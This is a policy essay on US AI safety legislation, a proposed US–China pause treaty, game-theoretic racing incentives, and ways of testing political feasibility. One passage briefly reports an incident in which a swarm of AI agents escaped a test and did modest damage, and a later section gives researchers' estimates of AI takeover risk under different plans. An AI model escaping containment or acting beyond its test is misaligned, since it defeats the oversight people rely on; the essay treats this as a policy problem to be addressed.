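|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and others | Federal safety requirements, audits and temporary orders to stop a model |
| Thune–Klobuchar plan | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |
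| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | A testing programme in the Energy Department |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A "kill switch" in powerful models, and shutdown orders from Homeland Security |
| Sanders–Casar proposal | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI |

Thune, the most powerful sponsor of any of the plans, was writing his with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week. A day later the negotiators were disagreeing about how far it should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

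Reports also differed on what the senators were proposing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care and a federal power to block a model. The same day, Basu described the Thune–Klobuchar plan as a narrower one for testing and reporting. If both were describing the same talks, the negotiators had not settled whether government could stop a release, which is the question that matters most for safety.

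By 29 September the talks were at a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. The House was leaving for six weeks. The only AI measure Congress might plausibly have passed before the election dealt with electricity costs, and *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) called it relatively toothless.

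Officials who could act without a vote moved sooner than Congress. On 4 October, three weeks after his "hoax" post, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. Both were real responses to the year's events, but a president can dissolve a task force as easily as he set it up, and a lawsuit over one incident doesn't set a general standard for future models.

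Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January. Within days of the election, their incoming members were preparing many AI bills, according to *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. An outline of the SAFE AI Act also appeared that month. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

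Congress could still pass legislation. On 3 December Trump signed a law to speed up environmental reviews of energy projects. The law had bipartisan support, although many Democrats objected, according to News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026). New chip export controls were also on track to pass in the annual defence bill.

The chip controls fit Kingdon's theory well. Smuggling and the scandal at Nvidia supplied the problem, three written bills supplied the proposal, and members of both parties wanted to be tough on China. The sponsors could also attach the controls to a bill that Congress passes every year. In September, frontier safety rules also had a problem to address and several proposals, but the president and the Speaker opposed the rules and the session was nearly over.

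### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give government much more than the disclosure laws in California and New York do. Under the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the duties grow with the developer:

- Every developer of such a model publishes a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it.
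- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development must also follow a published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, that can see unredacted records at any time.

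The federal bill's thresholds cover companies that California's SB 53 mostly exempts. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion of spending on AI would need an audit under the bill, but would fall below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. The bill would also require developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 does not.

The verification organisations resemble the private certifiers in Dean Ball's proposal, except that the largest developers could not opt out. If a verification organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions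 for lifting it, and at a hearing the secretary would have to justify it.

These rules answer most of the complaints about the June order against Anthropic. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified his order by the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a later secretary could argue that this is a separate ground that the limit doesn't cover.

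The July break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control, which developers would have to report, but it might not have justified an emergency order. This is because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A swarm of agents that escapes a test and does modest damage is arguably the best warning anyone will get, but under this definition the government might receive a report and have no power to issue an emergency order.

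The bill relies heavily on state capacity. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, with public comment on each, and would also have to license the verifiers and keep a register of developers. The commerce department struggled to keep a director at CAISI, its testing centre. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), raised a different objection, that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. This omission makes the capacity problem worse, because an understaffed regulator depends more on such reports.

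### Where a bill can fail

A federal AI safety law has to get past at least four veto points, meaning people or bodies that can each block a measure on their own.

The rival bills give the job of regulating AI to the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. Different committees oversee each department, so choosing a regulator also means choosing which members of Congress will supervise it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that even within Senate Commerce, the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, was outside the Thune–Klobuchar talks and opposed a light-touch approach. She will probably lead the committee in January and could then decide whether a bill gets a vote.

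Several members want to bypass the existing committees. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Senator Elissa Slotkin favours a joint committee of both chambers modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. Either would gather expertise in one place, but the existing chairs would have to give up some of their power to create it.

The second obstacle is the filibuster, the Senate practice by which most bills need 60 of 100 votes. The Democrats will need Republican support even with their new majority, so a bill like the Sanders–Casar ban has no realistic chance of passing in the next two years.

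The third is preemption of state law. Companies want it so they don't have to follow different rules in different states, but many Democrats refuse it unless the federal rules are strong. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatening states that had "onerous" ones with the loss of some broadband funding. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the companies still need Congress, and that gives safety advocates something to trade.

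They disagree about how much to ask for in the trade. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Its summary lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The act would leave in place state laws that protect children and state rules for people who use AI. Groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked for federal rules that states could add to, in a 16 September letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026).

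On paper, the exchange would be good for safety, since the federal bill is stricter than SB 53 on audits, penalties and emergency powers. But a hostile administration could write weak minimum requirements after the states had lost the power to write stronger ones. The bill reduces this risk a little by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. A clause restoring the states' powers if federal officials missed their deadlines would reduce it further. Roll Call described the bill's preemption as lasting three years, which would also limit the damage.

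The president's veto is the hardest obstacle. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Basu thought a federal consensus almost unimaginable in 2026 and probably until early 2029. If that is right, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast implies a substantial chance that AGI will arrive before any federal safety law does.

Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as useful because it should push members towards light-touch rules that Trump could sign. He might sign a bill that requires only testing and incident reports. But the lighter the rules, the less reason Democrats have to accept preemption in return, and some may prefer to wait for a new president. Waiting could make political sense and still be a bad choice for safety, since the models will keep improving in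 the meantime.

A veto is not certain either. In early November Trump said he did not mind guardrails that kept the United States from falling far behind China, though on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Congress overrode him once in his first term, on the defence bill he vetoed in December 2020. A safety measure in a bill like that would stand a much better chance than one on its own.

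### What people tell pollsters and what they vote on

A Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

Support is this broad partly because the question asked about "guardrails," which can mean Sanders's ban, the FRONTIER Act's audits, or the industry-led rules that the Republican senator Thom Tillis preferred. Thune favors guardrails, and Trump sometimes does too. The poll shows that very few people want no rules at all, but not how many would accept slower progress or higher prices in exchange for rules.

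It also cannot show how many people would change their vote over the issue. Even an opinion that nine in ten voters share may not decide any elections if they hold it weakly. Support for background checks was as high in 2013, but senators could safely oppose them because the voters who cared most about guns mostly opposed them too.

Sanders, an advocate, claimed that AI became a major campaign issue nationwide in 2026. Many voters who worry about AI are concerned about jobs, children or electricity bills. Those concerns can help elect people who later vote for a safety law, but they can also lead Congress to pass something else and feel that it has dealt with AI. Sexual deepfakes have identifiable victims and culprits, unlike an AI catastrophe that has not happened, and by August the Senate had already passed a bill letting the victims sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*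 (2026).

Campaign money, however, discourages Congress from acting against the AI industry. Newsweek quoted Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative, as saying that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". His view is too simple, because there are super PACs on both sides of the AI fight, and a member who angers one set of donors can now turn to the other.

### Scoring Anton Leicht's forecasts

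In early 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that AI safety had no political support to draw on because the public did not care enough, neither party had adopted the cause, and the parties had no quiet agreement on it.

This was a largely accurate description of Washington at the time. The federal government had just abandoned Biden's reporting rules, and no safety law followed that year. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 is only a partial exception. Child-safety groups and state officials did much to bring it about, and many senators were protecting the states' right to regulate without favouring any particular rule for frontier models.

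The judgement about public support looked much weaker within about twenty months, because AI safety had become a campaign issue and a Republican candidate in a close race had endorsed slowing down AI. Leicht's distinction between passive agreement and active pressure still holds, since nobody has shown that AI safety decided many votes.

His claim about the parties also needs revising. By September 2026 most Democratic leaders treated AI risk as urgent, although they had no agreed programme. Safety advocates now have allies leading a party that will soon control the agenda in both chambers. This also creates a new risk that Republicans will oppose safety rules because Democrats support them.

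Leicht came closest to being wrong about cooperation between the parties. Four of the five proposals in the September debate had sponsors from both parties, and in the House, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer were founding an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Republican Nathaniel Moran. But none of this had produced a law. Someone who ignored Leicht in early 2025 and spent the next year and a half expecting a bipartisan statute would have been disappointed. Still, anyone who had helped draft the FRONTIER Act would have had a bill to offer when members suddenly wanted one.

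Leicht's later advice to prepare for the months after the midterms was good. Nothing could pass before the election, control of Congress did change, and by early December Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) was reporting that the incoming majority wanted action. The weakness in the advice is that incidents do not follow the electoral calendar. The strongest pressure of the year came in September, when a narrower bill with agreed text might have had a chance, if only of a committee vote. Whether the months after the midterms offer a real chance to legislate depends on Trump, whose office was not up for election.

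Three months is also too short to prove that warnings never work. Solender pointed out that the Congress of 2021 and 2022 passed large bipartisan laws after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Its $280 billion law on semiconductors and research came more than two years after the pandemic began. Its gun law came nine years after Sandy Hook and a month after another school massacre, and it did less than supporters of the 2013 proposal had wanted.

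Public attention, the positions of individual politicians and the majority in both chambers all changed between early 2025 and late 2026, but the 60-vote rule, the committee system and the veto did not. A planner in 2025 who treated all of this as fixed would have given up on federal legislation too early. Expecting a shocking event to remove all these obstacles would have left them with no plan for getting a bill past Cruz's committee.

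## An international pause and the question of political will

Throughout the autumn of 2026, Congress could not agree on how to test frontier models. Some AI safety planners want an agreement that would be much harder to reach, under which the United States and China would stop building more capable AI and make everyone else stop too. An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They admit that the political will for it does not exist.

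### What the treaty would require

The United States and China would start as the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. An inspectorate would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Other countries could join as ordinary members. Those that refused would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them.

The central rule would ban training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit. To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would need written approval from one American and one Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre. People could keep using existing models but could not train them much further.

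A cap on computing power alone would not work for long, because each year better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third of what it was. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into faster AI chips. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would continue.

Each government would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility. Inspectors there would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to check that nobody was training a new model. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory. American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, and member countries would offer whistleblowers asylum. Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious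 site.

A violator would first face sanctions, visa bans and similar pressure. If those failed, or there was no time for them, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips, including chips in countries that never signed.

Most of these steps depend on a government keeping its word or controlling its own agencies and companies:

| Provision | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|
| Declaring all chip clusters | Each government searches its own territory honestly, including its military and spy agencies |
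| The training cap | Companies obey, and the state runs no secret project |
| The research ban | Each government polices its own scientists, some of whom need only ordinary computers |
| Surprise inspections | The suspected country lets the inspectors in |
| Attacks on violators | A country does not retaliate when another member bombs its data centre |
| Withdrawal | A country that wants to leave gives 12 months' notice and first gives up or disables its AI chip clusters |

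The inspection rule is the oddest of these. The Council has to approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their rule, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no country requested such an inspection in that convention's first 25 years.

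Scher and colleagues rely more on American and Chinese spies and satellites, and would give both countries everything the inspectorate learned. That is sensible, since neither would trust anyone else's word. But the Council would need consensus to declare a violation, so an American president who suspected China of one might have to choose between tolerating the uncertainty and attacking a nuclear power.

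Hidden chips seem less of a problem, at least at first. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, so 1,000 would take about 12 days. But a model trained with that much compute is well behind the frontier. The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, which gives spies and whistleblowers some time to expose them. The margin of safety shrinks if secret research continues, or if the US government knows as little about hidden clusters as it does about smuggled chips.

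Existing models have become a bigger worry since the draft, which assumed that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research. AI agents now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so inspectors would have to check what people were using the permitted models for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder than checking for new training runs.

### Why two countries might race anyway

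Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to pause or race, and each scores the outcomes from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The American score comes first.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China both prefer a mutual pause, worth 3 points to each, to a mutual race, worth 1. But each scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Promises to pause don't solve this commitment problem, because each country would still gain by breaking its promise. For example, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections, and then expanded its secret biological weapons programme.

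Verification changes the scores. Suppose a country that cheats has a probability *p* of getting caught before it gains anything, and that both countries then race. The cheat's expected score is 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. This falls below 3, the score for honest pausing, once *p* is greater than one-third. With a 50% chance of detection, the table becomes:

| | China pauses | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
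| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **US cheats** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

A mutual pause is now stable, since neither side gains by cheating on an honest partner. But a mutual race is also stable, because a country that expects the other to cheat still does better by cheating, with 1 point instead of 0.5. Good inspectors make a pause possible, but each government also has to expect the other to go through with it. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987 had intrusive inspections, and the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it.

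The more leaders think they could gain by winning the race, the better inspectors must be at detecting cheating. If leaders value winning at 10 instead of 4, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 78%. If they believe that superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it, they have little reason to cheat even when nobody is monitoring them. Scher and colleagues are counting on leaders to come to believe this.

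The tables also give both countries the same scores, although the United States is ahead. If Americans expected a race to be worth 3.5 to them, they would refuse a pause worth 3, however good the inspection. This is the main objection to *AI 2040*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, a US–China deal called Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike MIRI's halt, Plan A lets each country keep training models in data centres that the other can audit, under a ceiling they raise together.

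Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Friedman also argues that inspectors can show whether a country has broken a rule, but cannot give it a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and the balance of power change.

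Plan A's authors estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, Friedman reports. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, ranks a breakdown as a bigger risk than secret projects. If the yearly risk stayed constant, such a deal would have only about a 14% chance of lasting thirty years intact. MIRI's halt is a different bargain and might last longer or break down sooner, but Scher and colleagues want it to continue for decades if necessary.

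### When a country is not a single player

Incentives to race or pause act on a country's leader rather than on the country as a whole. Suppose that racing carries a 10% chance of disaster, spread evenly over ten years. A president with two years left would face about a 2% chance of one while in office. Most of the downsides of a pause, such as falling share prices and angry donors, would come straight away. A purely selfish president would therefore weigh nearly all the downsides against about a fifth of the benefit. Voters would also never see the disaster that the pause prevented.

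Leaders aren't purely selfish, and a catastrophe after they leave office could still kill them and their families. Some want a treaty as a legacy. Xi Jinping has no term limit, so he has more reason than an American president to worry about the 2030s. But a treaty would require him to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, and Friedman notes that the Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security.

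An American president also needs other people's consent. A treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it, as Donald Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, less than three years after the parties agreed to it. Data centre owners could bring claims in court. Intelligence agencies might resist declaring their chips, and under Allison's organisational model a president would struggle to make them.

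*AI 2040* largely assumes these difficulties away. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave believably. That is a fair way to work out what good policy would look like, but it makes the scenario poor evidence that the policy could happen. According to Friedman, its authors' individual estimates of Plan A's chances are only 3% to 15%. He argues that the plan gives each country the other's strengths, with America acquiring Chinese-style command over industry and China becoming as open to auditors as America.

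### From Bletchley to Manchester

Governments have so far made promises that require little of them. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep severe risks below limits they would set themselves, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept that promise.

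The summits then moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The February 2026 summit in Delhi focused on spreading AI's benefits. Dean Ball said afterwards that talking about very powerful AI seemed impolite in global policy circles, partly because people heard "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. Officials who see AGI this way would be hard to persuade to sign a treaty to halt it.

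The United States and China have talked directly about AI, but only a little. Their officials held the first formal talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was worthwhile, but neither country had to give up anything it wanted, and there was nothing to inspect. In MIRI's outline of how governments might work up to a treaty, such promises belong to the first of six stages. Later stages include hotlines, advance notice of large training runs, and trials of inspection methods.

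In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The Council heard further warnings about AI in September 2026. It can impose binding duties on countries, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so acting through the Council would still require both to agree.

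Britain is seeking an agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Almost any government could agree to human oversight, since none thinks it is giving up control. Disclosure and independent checks matter more for a later treaty, because they would give American and Chinese officials some practice in sharing information they would rather keep to themselves. They are also the parts that Trump, who opposes "robust regulation", is most likely to resist.

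### An antitrust suit over slowing down

A joint slowdown by companies needs government too. On 18 September 2026, days after the leaders of the main American developers called for a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

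American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Four companies can each legally decide to slow down, but if they agree with one another to do it, customers can claim that they received a worse product or paid more. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price on the grounds that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court held that Congress had chosen competition, and that the engineers could not overrule that choice for the sake of safety.

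The subscribers may well lose, because they have to prove an agreement and a public call for government to act is usually protected speech. But the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to keep executives out of private talks with rivals, where they would have to settle the details of any slowdown.

Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The president could already protect a joint pause under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The act allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

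### Is a pause worth asking for?

The sharpest argument about pausing concerned a domestic bill. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented their March 2026 proposal to stop the construction of AI data centres as a "reasonable pause". Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics", even for people who care only about catastrophic risk.

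He argues that AI is developing under fairly lucky conditions. Democracies control the supply of chips, several companies compete, and there is no large stock of idle computing power that someone could suddenly put to use. After a pause, investors would leave and some chips would go to other uses, but people would still know that advanced AI was possible. They would look for other ways to build it, perhaps in secret or with fewer chips. The next attempt might start under worse conditions.

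The political argument is more persuasive. Leicht expects moderates in both parties to reject a pause, so if one passed, it would be because people angry about jobs and electricity bills had allied with safety advocates. That coalition would not need the difficult parts of a pause, such as an agreement with China or limits on models that companies use internally. The pause might then slow only American companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

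A supporter of pausing published a point-by-point reply, arguing that a pause buys time to improve safety and so should not be treated as drawing a new future at random. The supporter added that public opinion on AI is changing quickly and that policymakers may come to fear extinction themselves. They argued that the US national security establishment would oppose a pause by the US alone, which would push the president to veto it or negotiate an international one. They also asked what Leicht's preferred measures, transparency and outside audits, would achieve if an audit found that a model was too dangerous to build.

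Leicht answered that this forecast left only a narrow path to success. Security officials would have to be powerful enough to delay a popular pause for months or years of negotiation, without having enough power or interest to kill it. He is probably right that nobody should count on that. The Sanders bill does, however, include one measure he expected a second-best pause to lack, a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without comparable safeguards. Chinese developers could still use the chips they already have and the ones China makes, but the ban would hinder them somewhat.

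The question about audits is a good one, and Leicht's plan to add "surgical" measures later doesn't settle it. The temporary orders in the FRONTIER Act partly answer it, since they would let the government stop one dangerous model without halting the whole field. But they would not help if every leading developer were about to build something equally dangerous.

The argument about the bill follows an older one about who should be asking for such measures. In September 2025, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* warned that safety advocates were "summoning spirits" they could not control. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued instead that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposed building a coalition around shared worries about concentrated power by talking to people in unions,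 churches and town halls.

The moratorium bill gives Leicht some support. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* accepts that Sanders is sincerely worried about the long-term dangers of AI but finds the bill more scattershot than his safety message. Lawmakers in at least 12 states had also introduced data centre moratoria, and few of them framed the proposals in terms of AI safety. An anti-AI movement is therefore forming whether or not safety advocates join it, and they probably can't prevent it, which weakens the case for staying out. Joining would still be a mistake if their support mainly helped to pass a pause that left China and secret projects untouched.

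*The AGI awakeness valley of doom* distinguishes two routes to a slowdown that advocates often conflate. In one, public outrage over many harms makes it politically damaging for politicians to support the industry. In the other, the US government becomes convinced that AI could end humanity and seeks something like a treaty. The first route seems easier to start, but only the second leads naturally to negotiations with China.

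### Greenblatt's four plans

In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out four plans for different amounts of political will:

- **Plan A:** a strong international agreement, with enforcement, allows a long slowdown and heavy spending on safety.
- **Plan B:** the US government makes a longer lead for American companies a national security priority, and they can spend some of that time on safety.
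- **Plan C:** government does little, but the leading company is willing to use up its own lead of several months.
- **Plan D:** the leading company is not very concerned, and perhaps ten people inside it work on cheap safety measures.

Greenblatt tentatively put the risk that AI takes over at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He has since become less optimistic about Plan A, the best case. Its risk is about 19% in figures published with *AI 2040*, to which he contributed. Political will would then cut the risk by a little over half, rather than by more than four-fifths as his earlier estimates implied.

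These figures are one well-informed person's judgements, not based on past cases, and one of them nearly tripled within a year, which suggests they aren't firm. The gap between them also isn't purely the effect of political will, because the worlds they describe differ in other ways. If the US and China signed a treaty, there would probably be unusually clear evidence of danger, and companies might behave more carefully even without a treaty. The figures also cover only AI takeover, so a deal that prevented a takeover but caused a war over inspections would still look good on this measure.

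### Planning for little will or trying to raise it

*Ten people on the inside*, an essay from Redwood, recommends starting research now on safety techniques that a company could use on a low budget. People in AI safety have reasons to neglect the low-budget case. Company staff would make their employers look reckless by describing how little delay those employers would accept. Outsiders worry that discussing low-budget measures will lead companies to settle for them.

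Greenblatt's figures allow a rough comparison of research and political advocacy. If there is a 50% chance that the world ends up in Plan D, research that cut the risk there from 45% to 44% would lower the overall risk by half a percentage point. Using the later figures, advocates would have to move about two percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A to get the same benefit. Nobody knows which is easier, but neither is obviously a waste of effort.

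Those who want more advocacy argue that planners treat political will as fixed when they could be changing it. A think-tank director making this case in the summer of 2026 said that most senior policymakers had never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. By one estimate, American AI governance had roughly 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Encouragingly, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. But members can discuss a danger without acting on it, as they did that autumn, and persuasion is slow. In one well-known study of doorstep canvassing, a ten-minute conversation shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

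Advocacy can also persuade people of only half of the argument. An official who learns that superintelligence is near, but not that it may be uncontrollable, will value winning the race more. This is the change from 4 to 10 in the payoff table, and it makes a pause much harder to sustain. Something similar happened when OpenAI's founders started the company partly because they were worried about AI. A campaign that mostly impresses ministers with how powerful AI will be could therefore do harm.

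*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports serious work towards restraint and argues that even limited or temporary success could make a real difference. It also warns that the pauses actually available could do more harm than good, even while a serious risk remains. This position seems a better guide than treating a global halt as the only plan or dismissing one because no government wants it today. A planner could support notice of large training runs or shared incident reports now and still oppose a unilateral moratorium.

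Some preparation for a treaty has to start before there is political will for one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to report reliably on their own use would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be physically present at the data centres. Friedman notes that, by *AI 2040*'s own assessment, much of the core work on verification has not started or is behind schedule. If a frightening event made both governments want a pause in 2028, they could sign an agreement within weeks, but they could not produce the equipment to verify it in that time.

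## Methods for testing a strategy against real political conditions

People who disagree about pausing AI often disagree about political feasibility, the chance that governments will adopt a measure and carry it out. Most of them argue from a few vivid examples. Policy analysts have better methods, although some that look relevant don't address feasibility.

### Auditing a proposal's assumptions

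An assumption audit lists the conditions that must hold for a proposal to work. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), audits five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's account of its own safety practices, the plan *Zero Trust AI Governance* from three civil society groups, the *Frontier AI Regulation* white paper, SB 1047, and a framework from a bipartisan group of senators.

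For each proposal, the auditors wrote down why to govern AI, what to govern, who would do it and how. They then looked at how these answers fitted together and listed the assumptions behind them. For example, a proposal that gives a job to an agency assumes that the agency has the people to do it, and one that relies on a tool, such as watermarks on AI-generated images, assumes that the tool works. Finally, they compared the five lists to see which assumptions recurred.

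Four of the five proposals assume that government has enough talent for technical tasks such as setting standards. Four also assume that independent auditors exist and could examine AI systems. All five rely on developers, users and officials sharing information. The proposals' assumptions about which safety techniques work differ much more. For example, only SB 1047 assumes that a developer can shut a model down completely.

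Finding steps that would help several proposals is useful to a planner who doesn't know which one will win. For example, training government testers would help four quite different plans, so it is worth starting before Congress chooses one. For this reason, Narayanan and colleagues recommend that policymakers work on shared assumptions.

An audit lists a proposal's assumptions but not how likely they are to be true. A single entry for government talent covers both Britain's well-staffed institute and CAISI, which spent much of 2026 without a permanent director. An empty entry is also ambiguous, because the proposal's drafters may have rejected the assumption or just not mentioned it.

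The political gaps are larger. CSET's tables clearly cover only one of the six assumptions behind idealised government, expertise. They don't cover whether an agency would resist lobbying or survive a change of president. Narayanan and colleagues say a government needs political will to regulate companies that lobby against it and to recruit scarce technical staff, but they don't measure that will. An auditor could fill some of the gap by naming the official responsible for each task and writing down what that person would gain by not doing it.

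Software can score many more proposals than human auditors can. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* describes a tool that scores an AI policy from 0 to 100 on safety, national security, antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy. Its developers interviewed 24 experts, collected 91 model policies and wrote 31 descriptions of things a policy might contain, such as independent audits or export controls. The software cuts a policy into overlapping passages of 200 words. It converts each passage and each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculates how similar each passage is to each description. The best-matching passage sets the policy's score for that description, and a weighted average of these scores gives the score for each subject. Testing requirements, for example, make up 25% of the safety score, and whistleblower protections 10%.

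Of the 91 model policies, 73 scored highest on the subject the developers had filed them under. The EU's AI Act scored 61 on safety and 53 on national security, and the same mixture of goals appeared in a test on 883 other documents. A safety bill that also has real security provisions can attract members of Congress who care little about safety.

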